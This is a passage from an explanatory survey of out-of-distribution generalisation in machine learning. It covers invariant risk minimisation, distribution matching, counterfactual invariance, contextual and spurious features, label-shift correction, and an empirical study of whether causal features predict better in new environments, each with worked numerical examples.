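The version with the volume control relies on colour even more than ordinary training does, because one number per environment can't show whether each output is correct. When colour and digit agree, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, slightly below the output of 0.96. When they disagree, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, well above the output of 0.29. Turning the volume down would lower both outputs, improving the first and worsening the second, and these effects cancel in both environments. Adding environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

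The failure is milder than it looks from the losses, since all three predictors follow the digit, are right 90% of the time in every environment, and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images of this kind, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training. On the original Colored MNIST, it did clearly better.

Results also depend on how the programmer enforces the penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two methods of enforcing it on an easier variant of Colored MNIST. IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69 with the first method and 0.47 with the second, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. A model that always answers "50%" also gets a loss of 0.69, so with the first method the penalty had removed the useful features too.

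Even IRM's exact definition can allow several predictors. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors are stable. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second has the lower loss in every training environment, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

### Matching the distribution of features

Many methods instead train a representation to have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or within each class:

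Φ(X) ⊥ E (overall), or Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y (within each class)

If nobody can tell from a network's features which hospital a chest X-ray came from, the network cannot use the hospital to guess the rate of pneumonia. These methods require the environment of each example to be known. Matching within classes also requires class labels, whereas overall matching can use unlabelled images from the hospital where the model will be used.

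Overall matching causes trouble when the classes are not equally common everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a training environment where half the labels are 1 and a new one where 90% are. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that is perfect in training must answer 1 half the time in the new environment, so it can be right at most 60% of the time. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

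Matching within classes avoids this problem, but Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that it can still select the wrong feature. In their counterexample, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s. The label is 1 when c is at least 0, and s is a shift that depends on the environment. Within each class, c is spread evenly over a range that also depends on the environment:

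| Environment | s | c, label 0 | c, label 1 | x₁, label 0 | x₁, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training B | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| New | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, and the rule "answer 1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" is always right there. In the new environment, this rule correctly labels only a quarter of the examples with label 1, and its accuracy is 62.5% if the classes are equally common. The difference x₁ − x₂, which equals c, predicts the label correctly in all three environments. Yet a method that matches distributions within classes would reject it, because c is distributed differently in A and B.

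Stable features often vary in this way. A model should use the shapes of handwritten digits, but these shapes differ from one group of writers to another. If c had the same distribution within each class everywhere, x₁ would no longer satisfy the condition and the counterexample would fail.

IRM's condition doesn't rule out x₁ during training either. In both A and B, the label is 1 whenever x₁ is at least 2 and 0 whenever it is at most 1, so the label is independent of the environment given x₁. The label is also independent of the environment given c, so IRM at least permits c, the right feature, while matching within classes rules it out.

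Mahajan and colleagues propose that inputs showing the same object, such as photographs of one person from different angles, should have the same representation across environments. They tested this on artificial data with a simple unstable feature and a more complicated stable one. In a new environment, ordinary training scored 58%, six methods that match distributions scored between 53% and 65%, and matching inputs with the same value of the stable feature scored 78%. A developer would rarely have the information about the stable feature that this matching used, but people can create matched pairs by rotating or recolouring an image.

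### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for individual inputs instead of distributions. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z when a change in Z alone never alters its output:

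f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Suppose a model uses the text of a product review to predict how many readers will find the review helpful. If replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model is not counterfactually invariant to the reviewer's sentiment.

Ordinary data cannot confirm counterfactual invariance, because no one observes the same review as its author would have written it in a different mood. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that ordinary data can test, which depend on the direction of causation. Readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the label. If sentiment and helpfulness are correlated because of a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z. When the label is the reviewer's star rating, it influences the text that explains it, and in this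 anti-causal case an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This second condition resembles matching within classes, with Z, an attribute of the individual review, in place of E, the source of the data. A predictor can satisfy either condition without being counterfactually invariant.

This approach needs only one environment, but it requires recording Z (or a good substitute for it) and knowing which way causation runs. In one test, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry a random signal Z, and made Z correlate with the rating. They then switched the signal and counted how often the predicted rating changed. Predictions changed in 1.4% of cases with the penalty that fits anti-causal data, and in 2.8% at best with the other penalty. In a second anti-causal task, with natural reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes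 of sentiment than no penalty.

Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Length is a cause of helpfulness here and may help predict it on every website, but a predictor invariant to sentiment has to ignore whatever part of the text sentiment affects. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor therefore does not always have the lowest worst-case error. It does under additional conditions, chiefly that the affected part of the text adds no information about the label once the rest of the text and Z are known.

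In the counterexample from Mahajan and colleagues, the four definitions give these verdicts on x₁ and c, with the shift s as the unwanted attribute and equally common classes:

| Condition | x₁ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Label independent of the environment given the feature | Holds in A and B, fails once the new environment is included | Holds |
| Same distribution overall | Holds in A and B, fails once the new environment is included | Fails |
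| Same distribution within each class | Holds in A and B, fails once the new environment is included | Fails |
| Counterfactual invariance to s | Fails | Holds |

Without the new environment, only counterfactual invariance separates the two features correctly, and it can do so because someone has specified that s should not matter. A developer who tried to enforce it through the testable condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y would still reject c, because c and s are correlated within each class. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

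### Stable sets and families of environments

Under each of these definitions, a claim that a feature is invariant is incomplete unless it names the other features the model uses and the environments being compared. In the toxin example, the symptom alone is unstable between the first two hospitals, but the symptom and the exposure together are stable. Adding the third hospital, with its less precise records, makes the same pair unstable.

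The training environments alone don't determine which other environments matter. Kamath and colleagues prove that a predictor can be stable across infinitely many, continuously varying training environments and still be unstable in the rest of the same family. They argue that which definition suits a problem depends on what people know about the environments that could arise. Counterfactual invariance replaces the list of environments with an attribute and a causal diagram, but its guarantees for new data cover only environments that share the diagram and have the same proportion of each label.

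The same holds for the self-driving car. The neighbouring car's speed is an unstable feature between a city with many crosswalks and a city where drivers mostly brake to turn left, because the same braking is more often a reason to stop in the first city. The set of features containing the neighbouring car's speed, its turn signal and the presence of a crosswalk may well be stable across both cities.

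## How the same feature comes to help in one setting and harm in another

A feature can predict well in one setting and badly in another because some other feature, such as the number of crosswalks, differs between them. This can also happen because the label becomes rarer or more common, the feature's own link to the label changes, or the evidence that normally outweighs the feature gets worse. Ignoring the feature is right in some of these cases and a serious mistake in others.

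### Another feature sets the direction

Suppose one-line reviews call a film "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad". Let X₁ be 1 if the adjective is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". Let X₂ be 0 if the review contains "not" and 1 if it doesn't. Let Y be 1 if the review is favourable and 0 otherwise, counting "not bad" as praise. Then Y equals X₁ when X₂ = 1 and 1 − X₁ when X₂ = 0.

Suppose the two adjectives are equally common, with or without "not", and that X₂ = 1 in 90% of the reviews on one website and 10% on another. Among reviews that contain "good", the favourable share is:

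P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1) = P(X₂ = 1) = 0.9 on the first website and 0.1 on the second

A model trained on the first website with only the adjective as input classifies 90% of reviews correctly there and 10% on the second. The adjective is still a cause of the label on both websites, since swapping "good" for "bad" always reverses what a review means. The worst-case guarantee for causal features does not apply because it requires all the causes, and this model leaves out X₂. A model that also uses X₂ can classify every review correctly on both websites.

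Without the adjective, the model would have 50% accuracy, because "not" alone does not predict whether a review is favourable. Yet a developer who has not recorded X₂ could easily conclude that the adjective is worthless, because "good" appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews when the two websites contribute equal numbers of reviews. Even with both variables recorded, invariant causal prediction would identify no causes, because favourable reviews are equally common on both websites and the empty set therefore passes its test.

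Reweighting the reviews from the first website until 90% of them contain "not" would produce a model that works on the second website but fails on the first. Reweighting makes sense only if the developer knows how common "not" is on the second website but cannot give X₂ to the model. Otherwise, the right response is to add X₂.

The same thing happens less dramatically whenever a model lacks a variable that matters:

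P(Y | X₁) = Σ_c P(Y | X₁, X₂ = c) · P(X₂ = c | X₁)

The first factor can be the same everywhere while the second varies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created such a case with American census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia were employed, but left out education. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

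Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points between California and Puerto Rico. The relation between features and income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. The researchers suspected that language was the missing variable, because such jobs require communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding each person's English proficiency from the census survey reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same variable did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, so which variable is missing depends on which places a developer compares.

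### Primary, contextual and irrelevant features

*The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* (Turney, 1996) formally defines features that matter only in combination. A feature Xᵢ is relevant given a set S of other features if, for some values, P(Y | Xᵢ, S) differs from P(Y | S). It is primary if it is relevant when S is empty, contextual if it is relevant only alongside other features, and irrelevant if no choice of S makes it relevant. When a program identifies spoken vowels, for example, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

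Turney illustrates the definitions with three two-valued features. One of them, X₃, is irrelevant and takes each value half the time whatever the others are. Leaving it out reduces Turney's table of probabilities to four rows:

| X₁ (primary) | X₂ (contextual) | Probability with Y = 0 | Probability with Y = 1 | P(Y = 1 given X₁ and X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
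| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Y is 1 in half of all cases. When X₁ = 1, Y is 1 in 44% of cases (0.22 out of 0.50), so the best guess is 0. When X₂ is also 1, Y is 1 in 53% of cases (0.16 out of 0.30), so the best guess becomes 1. X₂ is uninformative by itself, because Y is 1 in exactly half the cases for either value of X₂. The best rule using X₁ alone is right 56% of the time, compared with 60% for the best rule using both features.

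Turney defined these terms for a single distribution, and a feature can move from one category to another when the distribution changes. In the table, X₂ is 1 in 60% of cases. If that share rose to 90% and the last column stayed the same, Y would be 1 in 51% of the cases with X₁ = 1, so the association between X₁ and Y would reverse. At a share of about 86%, X₁ alone would give no information about Y and would count as contextual. Similarly, the adjective in the film reviews is primary on either website but contextual in an equal mix of the two.

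Finding contextual features in real data is hard. Chance makes almost every feature look slightly informative in a finite sample, so Turney suggested ignoring differences below a threshold. There are also too many combinations of features to check every one. Turney had no theorems or experiments to support the definitions, but suspected that features whose meaning depends on context might be typical.

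In a companion review, *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney describes five ways a developer can use a contextual feature. Suppose healthy people average 36.5 °C in the morning and 37.5 °C after hard exercise, and illness adds one degree. A reading of 37.5 °C then suggests illness in the morning and health after exercise. The developer can subtract the average for each context from the reading, add the context as an input to the model, train a separate model for each context, adjust the prediction afterwards, or change the features' weights. Turney combined three of these strategies in a simple classifier that compares each new case with the most similar known one. Accuracy rose from 56% to 66% in recognizing vowels and from 71% to 84% in predicting the outcome of hepatitis.

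### Punctuation, negation and word overlap

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that research on language models uses "spurious" both for irrelevant features and for features that matter only in combination with others. Their experiments concern natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but nobody could tell without the word "not". The director's name in a film review is an irrelevant feature, because replacing it does not affect whether the review is favourable.

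They describe the difference with two probabilities, which Judea Pearl had introduced in work on causation:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have the feature and the label y. It is the probability that the label would change if the feature did.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label y.

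Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Irrelevant features, such as punctuation, have low probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency. Negation and word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, are often necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence lowers the overlap and removes the implication. To estimate the probability of necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace such features in 20 random examples and judged the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation.

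The definition of spuriousness gives an odd result for features that reverse the label. In the film reviews above, adding "not" to a favourable review that lacks it always makes the review unfavourable. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is 0, even though "not" turns just as many unfavourable reviews into favourable ones. The definition leaves out those cases because it covers only examples that do not yet have the label in question.

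The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features matters for debiasing, which means training a model not to rely on a spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues tested two debiasing approaches on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They used MNLI, a standard collection of premises and hypotheses. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some hypotheses, mostly those labeled neutral, and the necessary feature was word overlap.

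The first approach balances the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. When the groups were examples with and without "!!", accuracy was similar on both. But models trained on examples with high word overlap did poorly on examples with low overlap, particularly where the premise implied the hypothesis. With high overlap, a model may only need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. The test is harsh because the model never saw the second group in training. It shows that balancing the labels doesn't make the groups equivalent, but balancing may still be useful. Joshi and colleagues note that it generally helps with necessary features too, because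 it gives more weight to rare combinations such as double negation.

The second approach removes the feature from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly deleted whatever directions in that representation allowed a linear classifier to detect the feature. Deleting "!!" had little effect on task performance. After about 300 rounds, when the method had mostly deleted word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap examples where the premise did not imply the hypothesis, which are the examples debiasing is supposed to help. Average accuracy across all examples fell less. Deleting negation did little harm at first, but accuracy eventually dropped suddenly.

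Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could detect each feature in the representation after debiasing, with higher scores meaning easier detection. Word overlap became slightly easier to detect, scoring 3.5 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.7 after four kinds of debiasing. The score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2 and 14.7 with two of the methods, but was 42.9 and 48.5 with the other two.

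A model should therefore ignore punctuation but not negation. For necessary features, a model needs more examples of the rare combinations, and it is hard to test whether it has learned them. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of MNLI examples in which the two sentences overlapped heavily but the first did not imply the second. It was right on only 56.2% of such examples in HANS, a collection written to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the lower figure may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

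Gardner and colleagues (2021) reject the distinction, proposing that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious", which would mean that no single word should predict the label. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Joshi and colleagues reply that this fits words that never affect the label but doesn't fit words like "not". A word can also predict nothing on its own, as Gardner and colleagues require, and still be essential, as "not" is in the film reviews.

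*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, still follows the older usage and lists word overlap and negation among the spurious features of MNLI. Disrupting the overlap lowers the predicted probability of implication by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Under Joshi and colleagues' argument, a drop like this shows that a classifier relies on overlap, but the reliance is a mistake only where the edits don't change the correct label.

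### The base rate changes

Suppose that 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom and 10% of people without it do. If half of a clinic's patients have the disease, then among those with the symptom the share who are ill is:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If only 10% of the patients have the disease, the share is:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The disease produces the symptom as often as before. The symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 9 in both cases, from 1:1 to 9:1 in the first and from 1:9 to 1:1 in the second.

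A model that keeps using the old odds can do worse than one that ignores the symptom. If the share of patients with the disease falls to 1%, diagnosing patients by the symptom is right 90% of the time, while declaring everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. But the symptom still raises a patient's risk from 1% to about 8%, which may be enough to justify a further test.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the term "label shift" for a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X | Y) the same. Its hypothetical example is a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the detector classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The true rate may be higher, because training on data with so few cases makes the detector more likely to classify doubtful cases as negative.

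The right response here is to weight each training example by q(y)/p(y), the new base rate of its label divided by the old one. In the clinic, when the illness rate falls from 50% to 10%, ill patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8. Patients with the symptom then contribute 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 on the ill side and 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 on the healthy side, which gives the correct probability of illness, 0.5. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the developer can correct its outputs in the same way without retraining.

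A clinic can find the new base rate without new diagnoses. If a share q of its patients is ill, the share with the symptom is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). A clinic that sees the symptom in 18% of its patients can solve for q and get 10%. Lipton and colleagues use a classifier's predictions in place of the symptom, and need to know only how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The classifier can be inaccurate, but the method fails if its predictions are equally common among the ill and the healthy.

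An alternative method, expectation-maximization (EM), starts with the old base rate as its estimate and corrects every prediction for it. The average corrected prediction becomes the new estimate, and the process repeats until the estimate settles. In the clinic, the estimate falls from 50% to 24%, then to 16%, and eventually to 10%. EM needs accurate probabilities, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proposes calibrating the model first, which means adjusting its outputs so that, for example, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. This combination was the best available until *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) improved on it in tests with handwritten digits and small photographs.

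Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on recent models that give probabilities for a list of options. They describe a bank where one customer message in ten is a complaint, until a service outage raises the share to four in ten. The odds that a message is a complaint rise sixfold, so a message that had a 50% chance of being a complaint now has an 86% chance. Jev, a commercial model, has no known base rate from training, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. Across simulated shifts, EM reduced the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no significant effect on three other datasets. But on hate speech the gap was already about 28 points before any shift. Recalibrating with labelled examples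 reduced the gap much more than EM did.

All of these corrections assume that the label influences the features. Suppose the feature is exposure to a toxin instead of a symptom, and 90% of exposed people fall ill, compared with 10% of others. If the exposed share falls from 50% to 12.5%, the base rate of illness falls from 50% to 20%. An exposed person's risk is still 90%, but the correction would lower the estimate to 69%. With a symptom, 69% would be correct. A developer therefore cannot choose the right response from the change in the base rate alone.

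### The feature's own link to the label changes

In Colored MNIST, the two labels are about equally common in both the training and test data, so there is no difference in base rates to correct. But an image of a given colour is more likely to have one label, by odds of 5.7 to 1, in the pooled training data, and the other label, by odds of 9 to 1, in the test data.

A changed link like this is more damaging than a change in how common each colour is. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared the two on photographs from CelebA, with gender as the label and hair colour as the irrelevant feature, and on a version of Colored MNIST with four colours. In one test, the networks met colours that were absent from training. In another, the colours were familiar but went with different labels. The table gives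 average accuracies over six networks for CelebA and five for the digits:

| Change between training and test | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 97.9% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 37.9% |
| New link between colour and label | 99.1% | 28.3% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Both | 97.0% | 67.7% | 96.7% | 20.9% |

An accuracy of 0.3% means that the networks relied almost completely on colour, even though they could have used the shapes of the digits. The combined change reduced accuracy less than the new link alone, probably because the networks had not learned to link unfamiliar colours to any answer, whereas familiar colours with new meanings led them to wrong answers.

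Ignoring colour is the right response if the developer knows nothing about the new environment. Adding a variable would help only if it showed how colour and label are linked there. The environment's name does this in training, but the model has never seen the name of a new environment. Correcting for base rates doesn't help, because they are the same across the environments. Some methods reweight the examples to make colour and label independent, which is a way of making the model ignore colour.

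A few labels from the new environment can make a harmful feature useful again. In the original Colored MNIST test, predicting the opposite of the label that colour was associated with in training is right 90% of the time, whereas predicting from shape is right 75% of the time. Five labelled test digits would reveal this reversal with 99% probability. Colour is useful in every environment of this dataset, and ignoring it is only a precaution for when the direction of its correlation with the label is unknown.

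### Better evidence degrades

A feature can also become more or less useful while its relation to the label stays the same. If cows and camels are equally common, and shape and background vary independently for a given animal, the odds from the two cues multiply. In a clear photograph of a cow on sand, the shape favours a cow by 99 to 1 and the sand favours a camel by 4 to 1. Together they favour a cow by 99/4, or about 25 to 1, so the probability of a cow is 96%. In a blurred photograph, the shape might favour a cow by only 1.5 to 1, while the sand still favours a camel by 4 to 1. The combined odds of a cow are then 1.5/4, or 0.375 to 1, and the probability is 27%.

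If these odds hold in both directions, a clear shape identifies the right animal 99% of the time, the background 80% and a blurred shape 60%. The background never changes the best answer for a clear photograph, but for a blurred one, relying on it raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Ignoring the background everywhere, or balancing the data so that it no longer predicts the animal, would lose those 20 points.

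The right response is to add a variable that measures the quality of the better evidence. Suppose half the photographs are blurred and a model cannot detect blur. Across all photographs, the shape is right 79.5% of the time and the background 80%, so the model's most accurate rule is to always follow the background. It does this even on clear photographs, where the background is still right 80% of the time but the shape is right 99% of the time. A model that detects blur can follow the shape in clear photographs and the background in blurred ones, which makes it right 89.5% of the time overall.

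In this case, a search for stable features could wrongly choose the background over the shape. Suppose 10% of photographs are blurred in one environment and 50% in another. The shape predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in the first and 79.5% in the second, while the background does so 80% of the time in both. Considered separately, only the background is stable. If the model is also given the amount of blur in each photograph, the shape's relation to the label is stable too.

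All this depends on the background remaining reliable. If cows in a new region stand on sand as often as camels do, the background indicates the right animal only half the time, and even a blurred shape is a better cue. The calculation also assumes that the two cues fail independently. Fog might hide the animal and also make sand look like dry grass. Multiplying the odds would then overstate the evidence.

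The example of the neighbouring car involves two of these mechanisms. The crosswalk helps determine what the car's braking means, and how much information the braking adds depends on how well the self-driving car can see. If the self-driving car can clearly see that the crosswalk is empty, that is much better evidence than its neighbour's speed.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

With some labelled data from the new setting, a developer can often work out what has changed. If only the base rate has changed, the same percentage of ill patients have the symptom as before, but a different percentage of patients with the symptom are ill. If the percentage of ill patients who have the symptom has changed too, the developer can look for a variable that makes the relation stable again, as English proficiency largely did in Puerto Rico. If no recorded variable does this, the relation may have changed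 because of something the data don't include. If the background predicts the animal as well as before but the shape predicts it less well, the developer should check the quality of the photographs.

Cai and colleagues offer a more general diagnosis for models with many features. They divide a loss of accuracy into three possible parts, caused by an increase in familiar but hard cases, a change in the relation between features and label, and the presence of unfamiliar cases. To measure the second part, they compare the model's errors in the two settings on inputs that are common in both. They find these inputs by training another classifier to tell the settings apart and giving the most weight to inputs it cannot assign to either one.

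In the West Virginia example, the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation, which suggested looking for a missing variable. Cai and colleagues then trained employment models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under. When the sample still included some older people, the method attributed the loss mainly to familiar but hard cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the sample included nobody over 25, reweighting could not help because there were no older people to give more weight. The method attributed the loss to unfamiliar cases, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

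Liu and colleagues applied this method to 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy had fallen by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, a change in the relation between features and label accounted for more than half of the loss. An expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers eight datasets and again finds that this kind of shift is the most common. Algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The datasets are tables about people and traffic, which often lack important variables. Photographs usually contain most of what people need to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect this kind of shift to be rarer there.

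Correcting for one kind of change between settings can make another worse. Cai and colleagues studied a network that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. With a popular method that makes the distribution of features more similar across the two periods, less of the accuracy loss came from unfamiliar features than with ordinary training. But the relation between those features and land use changed more between the periods, and the network was no more accurate on the newer images.

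## Tests of whether causal features predict better in new environments

A predictor that uses only causes has the lowest worst-case error if everything else can change without limit. Real hospitals, regions and years differ by limited amounts, so it may not do better in practice. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data about people, patients and colleges. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causes, up to the margin of error, both in the training environments and in a new one.

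### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

The tasks include predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted in a presidential election. The features have names, such as age or education, so Nastl and Hardt could look up research on how each one relates to the label. They defined these groups:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them.
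- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus features that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may influence them too.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue that they influence it.

Some features, such as the year of a survey, fit none of these groups. Only the models with all features used them.

The diabetes task uses data from an American health survey with about 1.4 million respondents. Models are trained on white respondents and tested on respondents of other races. Four of the 25 features are causal: education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Marital status counts as causal because research has linked marital stress to diabetes. Another 13 features, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise, are arguably causal. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for instance,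 but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six features are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them. They include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely, and health insurance, which people have more reason to get when they face the cost of treatment. The other two features are the respondent's state and the survey year.

The table gives the number of features in each group for six of the tasks:

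| Task | Training data | New environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other respondents | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People with a high school diploma | People without one | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | Northeast, North Central and West | South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
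| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | Patients with other insurance | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

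### All features did better than causes alone

The arguably causal features also did better than the causal ones on all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label every time.

The causal models did not make up for their lower accuracy with greater stability. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between the training and new environments with all features than with causal ones. The causal models had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where they predicted that every patient would survive. The drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable on 15 tasks.

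The size of the advantage varied widely. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% when always giving the more common answer to roughly 80% for models with all features. For diabetes, the range was only about 82.5% to 83.5%. Accuracy on diabetes also fell by 4 to 5 points with every set of features. Always answering "no diabetes" loses 4.7 points because diabetes is more common among the new respondents, so the change in the base rate could explain most of the drop. The income result is therefore much stronger evidence than the diabetes result.

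Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks that had any. On their own, the anti-causal features were no better in the training environments than always giving the more common answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt call the improvement "astounding", but two features can each be too weak to change a model's answer alone and still change it together. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and that finding high blood pressure triples the odds of it while finding obesity quadruples them. The probability is 25% given high blood pressure and 31% given obesity, so a model with only one of these features always answers "no". If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability given both is 57%, so a model with both features answers "yes" for people with both.

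Methods that search for stable features automatically did no better than ordinary models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal features. This was true of IRM and four other causally motivated methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. Nastl and Hardt could run invariant causal prediction on six tasks. It rejected every set of features as unstable on four of them and identified no causes on voting. On unemployment, it identified two features as causes, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the previous week, is an effect of being unemployed. Some of the rejected sets may still have been nearly stable, because with large samples (121,154 people for income) the test can detect differences too small to matter for prediction.

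Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed each causal feature one at a time, added each remaining feature one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features on each of 14 tasks. They trained another 468,000 models for these and some smaller checks. Only one task had sets of features that clearly predicted better in the new environment than all features together. In that task, models predict whether students at new schools will correctly answer a question in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy, and the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not favour selecting causal features.

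Some non-causal features improved predictions in new environments, including marital status for income, political opinions for voting and the hospital for sepsis. What a model learns about each hospital remains useful in the sepsis task because the environments differ in how long patients have been in intensive care, not in which hospitals treat them. In contrast, recognizing the hospital made the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues less accurate at other hospitals.

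### Small causal sets, missing causes and mild shifts

The five causal features for death in hospital are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. No doctor would predict death from these alone, and the vital signs doctors use are in the arguably causal set. Comparing 5 features with 7,491 therefore partly tests the effect of having more information. The arguably causal sets give a fairer test, but some are almost the same as the full set. For sepsis, the two differ by one feature. Tasks such as voting are more informative. For voting, the arguably causal set leaves out 18 of 54 features, including opinions on abortion and gun control, and removing some of these opinions from the full set significantly lowered accuracy in the South.

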